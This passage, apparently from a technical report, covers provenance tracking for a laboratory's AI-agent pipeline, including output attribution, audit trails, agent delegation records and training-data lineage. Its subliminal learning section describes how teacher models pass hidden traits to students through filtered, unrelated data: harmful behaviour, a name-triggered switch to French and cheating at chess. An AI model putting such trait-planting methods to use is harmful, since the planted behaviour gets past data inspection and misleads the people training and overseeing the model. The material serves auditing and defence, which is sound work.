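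Testing every selection of sentences is impossible, since even 100 sentences have 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections. Removing one sentence at a time from the full text took over two hours on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP avoids most of this time and cost by working in two stages.

- **Prune.** BLIP divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how relevant they are to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer. Each attempt includes all the blocks so far, so reaching the kth block means reading 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 blocks in total. If about eight blocks are not enough, BLIP switches to a binary search over the ranked list.
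- **Refine.** BLIP tries to delete the last sentence, then the two before it, then four, doubling each time the answer survives. If the answer changes, it restores those sentences and goes back to deleting one. It repeats the whole pass until there is nothing left to remove. Working from the end means that successive prompts begin with the same text, which model providers charge less to process again.

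The table gives results for five collections of 500 questions each, using GPT-4o mini. It shows the extra cost as a multiple of the original question's cost, and the times exclude the initial ranking.

| Source of the questions | Average length in tokens | Share of text that BLIP kept | Extra cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 8.0 seconds |
| Wikipedia | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 | 8.3 seconds |
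| Wikipedia, mostly questions that combine several facts | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 | 4.0 seconds |
| Legal contracts | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 | 9.8 seconds |
| Medical research | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 | 4.2 seconds |

Finding the source costs slightly more than getting the answer. The other two collections contained questions about large tables, for which the correct source rows were known. BLIP's selection always included those rows, and it included nothing else for 96% to 100% of questions. When asked to name the rows, GPT-4o gave exactly the right set for 62% to 79% of questions.

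BLIP returns only passages that it has checked reproduce the answer, so its guarantee is only as reliable as that check. When two answers differ in wording, a language model judges whether they mean the same thing, and in a separate test such judgments were right about 94% of the time. Randomness is a smaller problem because, with the models set to pick the most likely token each time, 50 repeats of the same question gave equivalent answers 97% to nearly 100% of the time.

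In a small study, eight people rated how well BLIP's passages helped them check answers. The average rating was 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages found by a search method. Some passages were too short for a human reader. One, for example, listed an officer under "Use of force details" but left it unclear whether the officer had used force.

### Enough for the model, but not always the reason

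BLIP works best when adding text doesn't undo an answer. Lin and colleagues call a task strongly monotonic if every larger selection that includes a verifiable provenance also gives the answer. They tested 100 random larger selections for each question, and 88% to 94% of them gave the answer, depending on the model. A task is weakly monotonic if the rest of the text can be added to each verifiable provenance one sentence at a time, in some order, without ever losing the answer. They found such an order for 97% to 99% of questions.

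They also state that on weakly monotonic tasks, every minimal provenance is strictly minimal. Their proof has a gap, because the chain doesn't have to pass through the selection that BLIP found. Suppose a text has four sentences, and the model gives the original answer only from sentence 1, from 1 and 2, from 1, 2 and 3, from 1, 3 and 4, and from all four. This task is weakly monotonic. But if pruning leaves sentences 1, 3 and 4, BLIP stops there because removing any one of them changes the answer, even though sentence 1 alone would have been enough. Strong monotonicity rules this out.

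A more serious problem is that a passage can reproduce an answer without explaining it. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is the same as the average of 3 alone, so BLIP may return only the number 3 as the source. Lin and colleagues give this example and warn against using the method for averages, negation or conditions on totals, which are also difficult for semirings. If the laboratory asked a model for the mean of S7's readings, BLIP might return one reading that happened to equal the mean and leave out the faulty one.

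Wrong answers have verifiable provenance too, because if a model misreads a document, some part of the document will usually produce the same misreading. That passage can still help the reader, since it may show where the mistake came from. Even a correct answer can come with the wrong passage. Asked when a paper appeared, a model may give the right year, but BLIP may find that year in the reference list, where it belongs to another paper. BLIP can look for several passages for a person to compare, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all.

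### Testing the calibration note

Suppose f1 gives a raw signal of 84 for S7, and n1 gives a calibration factor of 0.05, so the reading is 84 × 0.05 = 4.2. The correct factor was 0.04, which gives a reading of 3.36, below the limit of 4.0. The laboratory kept the full prompt from e1 and can still use the same model. The table shows what the laboratory would find in three cases, with the model's output for each version of the prompt.

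| How agent A got 4.2 | Without n1 | With the corrected n1 | Passage BLIP returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| It multiplied the signal by the factor in n1 | No reading | 3.36 | The signal and the factor |
| It copied 4.2 from f1, which already listed it | 4.2 | 4.2 | The line with 4.2 |
| It would use a remembered factor of 0.05 if no note were present, but follows a note when there is one | 4.2 | 3.36 | The signal only |

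In the first case, all three tests identify the note as a cause. In the second, none of them does, and the laboratory has to find out how the instrument calculated 4.2. It may have used the same wrong factor. In the third, removing n1 changes nothing and BLIP leaves it out, but the correct note would have produced a different row. Replacing the note is therefore the better test here, because it shows what the laboratory would have recorded with the right calibration. This works only when someone knows the correct value. Otherwise, the laboratory can try a different factor and see whether the reading changes with it.

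These tests cover one model call. Agent A probably made several, and repeating only the last one leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Without n1, A might have searched for another calibration or asked the technician. Lin and colleagues leave multi-step chains to future work. The tests also need the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time anyone doubts the calibration, so it is safer to run BLIP while the pipeline is running.

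At that point the laboratory could also guarantee the dependency by changing how it generates the response. Costa and colleagues mention an approach that identifies which messages influenced a response and then regenerates it from only those messages. If the laboratory stored the regenerated response as r1, its label could leave out everything the model didn't receive the second time. The full context would still have influenced which messages were kept.

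At e4, a rerun without w1 would probably still produce "S7 passes", since q1 lists S7. The laboratory could then drop w1 from the expression for the claim, shortening it from (r2·t1 + r3·t1)·w1 to r2·t1 + r3·t1. The shorter expression would be correct for the page as it was that day. But if the page had reported a recall of the instrument, agent B might have written something else, and the laboratory would have to put such a notice into the prompt to find out.

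## Human edits, approvals and transfers between organisations

The laboratory can rerun a model call without the calibration note, but it can't rerun the chemist's change from 4.2 to 4.8 or the manager's approval of c1. For those steps, it has only what a person or software recorded at the time.

### Edits to data

Unrecorded human changes were a problem for scientists before AI agents existed. Some simulations run for weeks on supercomputers, and scientists adjust the settings along the way, often without noting what they changed. Souza and Mattoso, in *Provenance of Dynamic Adaptations in User-steered Dataflows*, extended PROV to cover such changes. Their model, PROV-DfA, records each change as an activity called an Adaptation, with a time and an optional description. The relation wasSteeredBy links the Adaptation to the person, and wasRevisionOf links the new value to the old one. If someone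 deletes a value, the provenance database keeps it but treats it as deleted. PROV-DfA also links each change to the computing steps it affected, so scientists can later check its effect on them.

For e2, the laboratory could record:

```
wasSteeredBy(e2, chemist)
wasGeneratedBy(r2, e2)
wasRevisionOf(r2, r1)
description of e2: "Measured S7 again on the second instrument"
```

The second line differs from PROV-DfA, which connects the new value to the change with wasInformedBy. In PROV, that relation can only link two activities, so a program that enforced PROV's rules would reject such a record.

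PROV treats a revision as a kind of derivation, so a search for everything that might depend on n1 would still flag r2. The chemist's description would let someone clear r2, but it is only the chemist's word. A link to the second instrument's file would let an auditor check it. PROV-DfA requires neither the description nor the link.

*Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows* (Souza, Silva and colleagues, 2019) presents DfAdapter, a tool built on the same idea, and tests it on a fluid simulation from the oil and gas industry with more than 50 settings. Programmers first insert steering points in the simulation's code, usually at the start of a loop. A change takes effect at the next round, so no round runs on half-changed settings. Recording the changes took less than 1% of the running time, and the scientist could work out which changes had affected accuracy and speed.

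DfAdapter covers only changes that go through its steering points, so a chemist who types 4.8 straight into a database program would bypass it. A database trigger, a rule that runs whenever a row changes, could save the old value, the new value, the account and the time, but not the reason. This record would still help the laboratory judge agent A, because A looks more accurate than it is if the table contains only corrected rows.

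### Edits to code

The pipeline also depends on code, such as the query at e3. Version control systems such as Git store every revision of code with its author, and the command "git blame" shows which revision last changed a line. Git records whoever submitted the change as its author, even if a coding agent wrote it. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that git blame can't show whether a change came from a person, an AI or both.

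*Agent Trace* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, proposes a common format for that missing information. A record lists ranges of lines in each file and can label each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the lines. To find out who wrote line 12, a program uses git blame to find the revision that last changed it, looks up the record for that revision and finds the range that includes the line. If a coding agent wrote e3, the laboratory could follow the link to the conversation and see who decided that any one reading above the limit was enough.

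Ordinary work on the code can break this chain. If a developer later renames a column in line 12, Git blame points to the developer's revision, and the agent's part is hidden unless that revision has a record too. That record might label the line "mixed", which covers both a person's edits to AI code and an AI's edits to a person's code. Developers also often rebase their work, which gives the Git revisions new identifiers, so older records point to revisions that are no longer in the history. Cursor leaves the handling of rebases and merges to whoever implements the format. A record can include a hash of the lines, which lets a tool find them after they move, but changing a single character changes the hash.

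Adoption of Agent Trace is at an early stage, and the format is still a request for comments at version 0.1.0. In April 2026 Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, put it in its "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams. *agent-trace CLI*, a command-line tool, implements the format for Cursor and Claude Code and shares the records through git notes, which attach data to a revision without changing it. Git AI also keeps AI authorship in git notes but stores the transcripts outside the repository. Cursor's own dashboard, which shows how much committed code AI wrote, is officially separate from Agent Trace, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*.

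The label "AI" applies equally to lines that a developer studied for an hour and lines that a developer accepted unread.

### Approvals beside technical events

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, put people's decisions in the same time-ordered log as technical events such as training runs and software releases. They define three kinds of decision:

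- An approval authorises something, such as the release of a model version.
- A waiver allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose.
- An attestation is a statement that someone vouches for, for example that a licence permits the use of a dataset.

Each log entry records who made the decision, the reason, the models, datasets or deployments it applies to, any limits, and the supporting documents. A chain of hashes makes later changes to the log detectable.

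Ojewale and colleagues explain the need for an audit trail with two invented cases. In one, a customer follows mortgage guidance from a bank's chatbot, and the bank's underwriters then judge the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. The bank has to establish which version of the model the customer was talking to, with which prompt template and settings, who approved its release to those customers, and whether anyone made an emergency change. Without an audit trail, an investigator would have to gather those facts from configuration files, experiment records and emails instead of filtering one log by deployment and reading the events in order. The investigator must still find out why the chatbot gave that advice, because the log shows the order of events but not their causes.

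In the other case, a health system uses an assistant to draft visit notes and follow-up plans, which clinicians are supposed to check. Staff later notice delays in following up abnormal test results. Clinical leadership had approved a limited rollout in adult primary care, so investigators can check whether a delayed case came from a clinic outside that approval. The investigators also want to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits.

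These entries suit decisions about whole systems. The common fields in Ojewale and colleagues' format identify a model, a dataset and a deployment, but not an individual output. The manager at e5 approved one sentence, so the laboratory would have to put the identifier of c1 in the free-form details. Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that the log is practical, and they leave how auditors would use it to future work.

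### What the approver saw

A name and time at e5 don't show whether the manager checked the calibration. Adding the identifier of c1 would prove only that someone using the manager's account approved that claim, not that the manager knew a chemist had overwritten one reading and somebody had typed in the other.

A better record would include what was on the approval screen: the exact wording of c1, the version of q1, any warnings and the list of sources. It could also log which of these the manager opened. Storing the exact wording also prevents somebody from changing the claim afterwards and leaving the approval attached to it. If the manager skipped a required check because a client was waiting, a waiver would show that the check was skipped deliberately rather than forgotten.

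A full record of the screen can't show how carefully the manager read it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an AI safety report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that human review can be undermined by cognitive overload and by automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. A manager who must approve 200 routine claims a day, for example, has little attention left for an unusual one. The report suggests approval steps for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual.

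The clinic's figure, the share of drafts that clinicians accepted with minimal edits, is easy to log and hard to interpret. If clinicians accept 95% of drafts unchanged, the drafts may be excellent or the clinicians may not be reading them. A test with planted errors would separate the two. If the laboratory slipped 20 false claims into the manager's queue and the manager stopped 8, the catch rate would be 40%, and the approval of c1 would count for little. (A clinic would have to run such a test on practice cases, since a planted error in a real patient's notes could do harm.)

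### Passing identifiers from one service to the next

Suppose an outside company runs agent B for the laboratory. One organisation then holds the records of e1 to e3 and another holds those of e4, and an auditor can join them only if they share identifiers. The W3C's Trace Context standard adds two identifiers to each web request, one for the whole job and one for the step that sent the request, like those in OpenTelemetry's spans. Neither shows who authorised the work.

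*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to audit how agents delegate tasks and interact. In its example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents departed from the request.

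One proposal defines four types of record. Interaction records cover what passes between a person and an agent, including approvals and refusals. Action records cover calls to tools and services. Delegation records show who handed authority to whom and with what limits, and authorisation transition records show how permissions changed over time. The service that receives a request records what it received, so an auditor need not rely on the agent's account.

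When agent B fetches q1, the action record might contain:

```
trace_id           job-17
parent_id          report-request-3
actor              agent B
on_behalf_of       laboratory
action             read q1 from the results database
delegation_chain   laboratory, agent B
permission         read results, until 11:00
```

An auditor could replay the permission changes to find out what B was allowed to do at any moment. Kühlewind and Birkholz's illustrative records show why this is useful. One agent has permission to write to a calendar, and a minute later it gives a sub-agent permission to send email. Unless another record grants the first agent access to email, it has passed on authority that it didn't have.

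Their sample approval has the same weakness as the entry for e5. It contains the permissions before and after the change, the user who approved it, and a pointer to an earlier event, but does not include what the user saw. That would have to be in the record of the earlier event.

Every step also has to preserve the chain. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal on a mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited permissions. The step at e4 could easily be one of these. An API key is in effect a password for programs, so if agent B uses the laboratory's key, the database may log the laboratory but not B.

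The chain can also break when a person handles the data. The chemist opens r1 in a different program, perhaps hours after e1, and no web request connects the two steps. The job's identifier would reach e2 only if agent A had stored it in the row, for instance in a separate column.

Sharing identifiers could also let the outside company infer how large the laboratory's workflow was and who had taken part earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the delegation chain with an opaque identifier where work leaves an organisation. An auditor would then need someone who could translate it back into the chain. Their design also doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

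The proposal has no official standing so far. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined on 6 July 2026. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of the draft on 7 September. This version is an individual submission, expires on 11 March 2027, and uses placeholder field names.

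### One name, several agents

In all these records, as in PROV-AGENT's first implementation, an agent's name is taken to mean the same thing in every entry, though the company may have replaced agent B's model or rewritten its prompt between entries. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) therefore asks model developers to announce material changes, and organisations that run agents to have an agent's credentials recertified when the agent or its model changes.

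Some agents have the opposite problem of existing for only minutes. Software can create, copy and delete an agent for a single task, too fast for permanent credentials to be practical. The laboratory could handle both problems by recording each run separately and linking it to the exact model version, prompt and tools it used. "Agent B" would then be only a convenient name for the series of runs.

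It would still need a rule for when B has changed enough to count as a different system. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows how such rules go wrong in record systems generally. A system's declared rule for when two records concern the same thing may differ from the rule its software applies, even if every record is correct. In Case's example, the declared rule treats all versions of a text as the same thing, but the software separates them because the version number goes up with every edit. If the company gave B a new identifier after every corrected typo in its prompt, B's history of errors would be split into pieces too short to reveal a pattern.

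Case's audit looks for pairs of records that the declared rule assigns to the same agent but the software assigns to different ones. It doesn't count the reverse as a failure, though it is worse for the laboratory. If B keeps its identifier after a model change that creates a new agent under the laboratory's own rule, the old model's good record will count in favour of the new one.

### Signed files and copied text

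Trace identifiers connect programs, but the report that agent B writes goes to people. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching provenance to the file itself. Software that makes or edits a file adds a signed manifest, which can name the tool, list the edits and refer to the source files. The signature covers a hash of the content, so a program can detect later changes to the file. A valid manifest on B's report would establish who signed the record and that the file still matches it, but S7 could still fail.

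The manifest is easy to lose. A platform that compresses an uploaded image may discard it along with the other metadata, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. If the manager copies "S7 passes" into an email, the manifest doesn't go with the text. The client can't conclude anything from its absence, because most files and messages never had one.

The C2PA standard offers a partial remedy, since a hidden watermark in the content, or a fingerprint computed from it, can lead a program to a stored copy of the manifest. This works far better for images and audio than for a two-word claim. For text, the laboratory could write the reference into the sentence, as in "S7 passes (result q1, report 212)". Anyone can delete the reference, but it survives copying. Adoption is a further obstacle. In their discussion of child safety and image-based abuse, Bengio and colleagues name standardisation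 and adoption as the main barrier for detection tools, watermarks and content-metadata standards.

### Who keeps the trail joined

The Singapore Consensus expects whoever operates the orchestration layer to keep audit trails coherent across agents and organisations, though it describes its findings on agents as exploratory. The orchestration layer is the software that hands out work to several agents and collects their results. If the laboratory's own software calls the outside company's agent, the laboratory is the operator. Its contract with the company should then require the agent's logs to use the laboratory's identifiers.

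In the flight example, the user, the agency and the airline each have an agent, and none of them controls the others. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on each party to record its own part and on shared identifiers to connect the records. They want an independent service to sign and register them, because an agent's own log isn't enough to settle a dispute with an outsider.

Ojewale and colleagues offer two ways to connect logs that companies won't share. A neutral party could run one ledger for all of them. Or each company could keep its log private and publish signed pointers to individual entries, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash of the output. With a pointer to the entry for e4, the laboratory could confirm that its copy of c1 matched the company's record and that the company hadn't changed that record since. Someone would still have to read agent B's prompt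 to find out whether B had seen a recall notice on the web page w1, so the laboratory would need a contract requiring the company to keep the prompt and show it to an auditor.

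## When AI output becomes training data

The lineage of c1 may continue after the manager approves it. Suppose the laboratory collects 10,000 claims like c1, each with the readings it was based on, and uses them to fine-tune an existing model, that is, to train it further. The new model, M, later writes "S8 passes" about a fresh sample, and someone asks whether the wrong calibration in n1 influenced that claim.

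To test a single model call, the laboratory can remove an input from the prompt and repeat the call. It can't do this with a training example, because the example isn't in the prompt. During training, the software compares the model's prediction of the next token in each example with the real token. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real token more likely. Each example changes weights that other examples have already changed, so no weight belongs to c1, and M uses the same weights for every answer. An edge from c1 to "S8 passes" would have no better basis than an edge from any of the other 9,999 claims. If the laboratory drew them all and M wrote 1,000 claims a day, the record would grow by ten million edges a day without showing which training claims affected which answers.

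Provenance polynomials don't help either. If M's label is the product of all 10,000 claims, setting c1 to 0 deletes M, although a model trained without c1 would be almost the same. If the label is the sum, it means any one claim was enough to produce M, which is false.

The laboratory could still train M again without c1, but this would rarely show anything, because two runs on identical data may differ by more than one example's effect. If 300 of the claims rest on n1, though, it could leave out all 300 and compare the answers. To do that, it needs to know which claims went into M and which of them trace back to n1. Lineage can therefore still be traced through training, but more coarsely, from the note to the claims, from the claims to a version of the dataset, and from the dataset to the model.

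### Traits that pass through unrelated data

It's tempting to skip that record and check the dataset instead. If every claim in it is correct, it shouldn't matter which model wrote them. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that it can matter. In these experiments, one model picks up a trait from another model's output although the output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

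1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the system prompt.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

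*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' student models named owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline when their teacher model had a preference for owls. Teacher models with broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on to students through the numbers they generated, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with negative associations.

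Gisler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love dolphins, as a teacher model. It paraphrased ordinary sentences about unrelated subjects, and a second model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins instead, the gain was still 18.1 points. The effect varied a lot by animal, with a gain of 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and no statistically significant gain for owls.

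Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that traits other than harmless animal preferences also transfer. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, which learned from number sequences, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. In several of these experiments, they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which strengthens the effect. A laboratory that collects only finished claims would not have those probabilities.

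### Does the student need the same base model?

Dubiński and colleagues report that in the original experiments the owl preference passed between copies of one base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same weights, under suitable conditions a training step towards the teacher's output moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, whatever the output is about.

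*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tests this on small open models, including versions of one model that differ only in their starting weights or the order of their training data. The table shows how often a student trained on number sequences beat every control student, and by how much it typically beat its own control in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
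|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The transfer was statistically significant in every row, so a shared base model is not strictly necessary, but it made a large difference when students learned from number sequences. When they learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

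Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In one of their tests, a student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt was the same in training and testing, but was 12.9% when the system prompt was empty in testing. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights rather than a small add-on (a common method called LoRA, which takes less compute), so they call it an artifact of LoRA. That seems too strong, since Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. The sensitivity to prompts is harder to dismiss, and it means a student can pass a test for a trait under one prompt and fail it under another.

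### Why reading the data is not enough

A better filter might help if it could target the right tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the transfer of traits to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Ignoring these tokens in training mostly prevents the transfer. But finding them requires running the teacher alongside a version without the trait, so whoever builds the filter must already know which model wrote the data.

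Sometimes the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number overall, not in any particular list of numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only these frequencies. In the Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, compared with 5–36% in the OLMo models.

A chemist can therefore confirm that "S7 passes" is correct without learning anything about what agent B's model might pass on to M. Two-word claims probably leave little room for a hidden signal, while full reports in B's own wording would leave much more. Nobody seems to have tested data like the laboratory's.

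Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the generating model directly for unwanted traits. But testing for a trait doesn't reliably show how much of it the model will pass on. Tang and colleagues built teacher models that expressed a preference about equally strongly, though some had learned it from documents that placed it at the beginning and others from documents that placed it at the end. The teachers passed on the preference to substantially different degrees. A good record would therefore also cover the data that trained the generating model.

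### What to record

According to *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), results from synthetic data depend on the exact generating model, the prompt, the sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and the filtering. Few of the studies it surveys report these fully enough to reconstruct the data. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, recommends fixed, versioned manifests that also show where upstream information is missing.

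The laboratory could write its own record in PROV, using the standard's hadMember relation to say that a collection contains an item:

```
used(e4, modelB_version)       wasGeneratedBy(c1, e4)
used(filter1, claims_v1)       used(filter1, filter_rules)
wasGeneratedBy(claims_v2, filter1)
hadMember(claims_v1, c1)       hadMember(claims_v2, c1)
used(train1, claims_v2)        used(train1, base_model)
wasGeneratedBy(M, train1)
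```

A forward search from n1 now reaches M, provided it follows hadMember from c1 to the dataset. It's worth keeping claims_v1 as well as the filtered version. If the filter kept only claims that a manager approved, M may have been trained on almost no failing samples, and you couldn't tell why from the filtered set alone.

Software for managing machine-learning experiments already tracks versions, lineage and settings, as *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) notes. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) lists several formats for sharing this information with outsiders. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for machine-readable lists of a product's components, with extensions for models and datasets. Datasheets describe datasets and model cards describe models, both mostly in prose.

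### How often anyone records it

Most public datasets have little usable lineage. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites Kapitsaki's audit of 11,682 popular dataset cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets. Only 3.47% of the cards described the source data. The paper also cites a study by Yang and colleagues, which found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets but only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

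Models are somewhat easier to trace, at least those with likes. Jewitt and colleagues started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one like, plus their ancestors. Of these 152,246 models, they could link 39,942, or 26%, to a training dataset listed for the model or one of its ancestors. The other 92% of models on the site, which have no likes, are probably harder to trace.

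Licence and copyright information also gets lost downstream. When a dataset had a complete licence text and copyright notice, 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. When a model had both, 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated component lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models and scored them at 54.31 out of 100 on average. The score covers documentation in general, so it is little help in judging whether a model's training data can be traced. Even documentation that names a model's parent can omit how one was derived from the other. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) predicts such missing labels from other metadata. A laboratory that uses such predictions should mark them as inferred.

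### Planted markers

Suppose an outside company trained M and cannot or will not say what data it used. If the laboratory suspects that the data included its own claims, it can test M, though some of the best tests need preparation.

*DyePack* (2025) mixes marker questions into a published test set. A model that trains on them learns to give a particular answer when the marker appears. With ten possible answers, a clean model, meaning one that didn't train on the test set, has a 1 in 10 chance of giving that answer by luck. With a single marker, two of five clean models gave it. With four independent markers, the chance that a clean model matches all of them would be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

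Unique strings are simpler. *AgentFairBench* (2026) searched 528 texts from models that had never received its string and flagged none. A match would show that text from the dataset had reached a model, though possibly through a prompt rather than training. A paraphrase would remove the string. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses markers that steer the topic, and these still worked after full paraphrasing, with an AUC above 0.86. (AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

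The laboratory could use an invented sample with an invented reading as a marker. It would have to label such samples in its own database, or a false assay could end up in a real report.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark in the text can also leave a mark on a model that trains on it. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, use a watermark that replaces the randomness in a model's choice of words. For each candidate token, a function of the secret key and the three preceding tokens gives a number R between 0 and 1. The model writes the token with the highest value of

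R^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.4, the values are 0.81 and 0.16, so the model writes the first. Averaged over keys, each token still appears with its normal probability, but the chosen tokens tend to have a high R. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token and watermarked text averages more.

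To test for training, Sander and colleagues gave a student model the watermarked solutions to maths problems that it had trained on, and scored the token it predicted at each position. The probability of such a high score by chance was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The test required the watermark key, the training texts and the student's predictions. The earlier *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) detected training with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

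Such tiny probabilities are reliable only if the assumption about how an innocent model behaves is correct. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) notes that, with some kinds of watermark, an innocent model whose language resembles the generator's will also predict marked tokens unusually often. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports false-positive rates slightly above its 1% target for control students trained on unmarked text. An auditor should therefore run the same test on models known to be innocent.

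### Tests with no preparation

A membership test checks whether a model was trained on a particular text. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. They slide short windows along the text and count how many the fine-tuned model predicts better than the base model does. The test's AUC averaged 0.839 over eleven datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of the training examples, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method.

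These rates give little support for an accusation based on a single claim. Suppose the laboratory tests 10,000 claims and the company trained on 100 of them. The test would flag about 15 of the 100 and about 99 of the other 9,900, so only 13% of its flags would be right. A claim as short as "S7 passes" has barely enough tokens to fill a window. Results are weaker still for text from a model's original training rather than fine-tuning. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings.

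It can be easier to identify the "teacher" model whose answers were used to train a "student" model than to identify the generated text itself. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only the models' answers. It counts short grammatical patterns in the student's answers and compares them with those of several candidate teachers. SCOUT identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the candidates, it did not name another model. It also correctly traced all 12 public models descended from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, even though most of them had been trained further without any more of R1's answers.

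SCOUT can only identify a model that is on its list, and its accuracy drops sharply when the list includes close relatives. In subliminal learning, the teacher may be an ordinary model with one extra line in its prompt, and SCOUT would probably have difficulty distinguishing it from the same model without that line. Jang and colleagues also found that further training can make an earlier teacher undetectable, so a negative result doesn't show that M never learned from that teacher.

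Correctly naming the source does not show whether it changed M's behaviour, as *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) argues. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* addresses that question more directly by identifying acquired traits from the difference between the student's weights and the base model's, without the training data. The laboratory could do the same for M only if the company gave it M's weights.

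## Storage and running costs

Capturing provenance slows the pipeline, storing it takes disk space, and each query takes computing time. A design can reduce one of these burdens by increasing another. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) explains that GProM, a program that adds provenance to existing databases, stores no lineage and computes it when a user asks. The laboratory could do this for e3 if it kept the old rows, but not for e1, because the prompt that agent A's model received is lost unless something saved it at the time.

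### Time added to a run

Capturing provenance can make database queries much slower, and Summers and Wu cite slowdowns from 20% to 10,000 times. Totals and averages cause most of the slowdown. To record the provenance of a total over a million rows, a system has to write out every one of those rows. One common method copies each result row once for every way it arose. On a 10 GB benchmark database, it made two queries take roughly 20 to 750 times as long. In a separate test, a query that only joined two tables took hardly any longer than usual.

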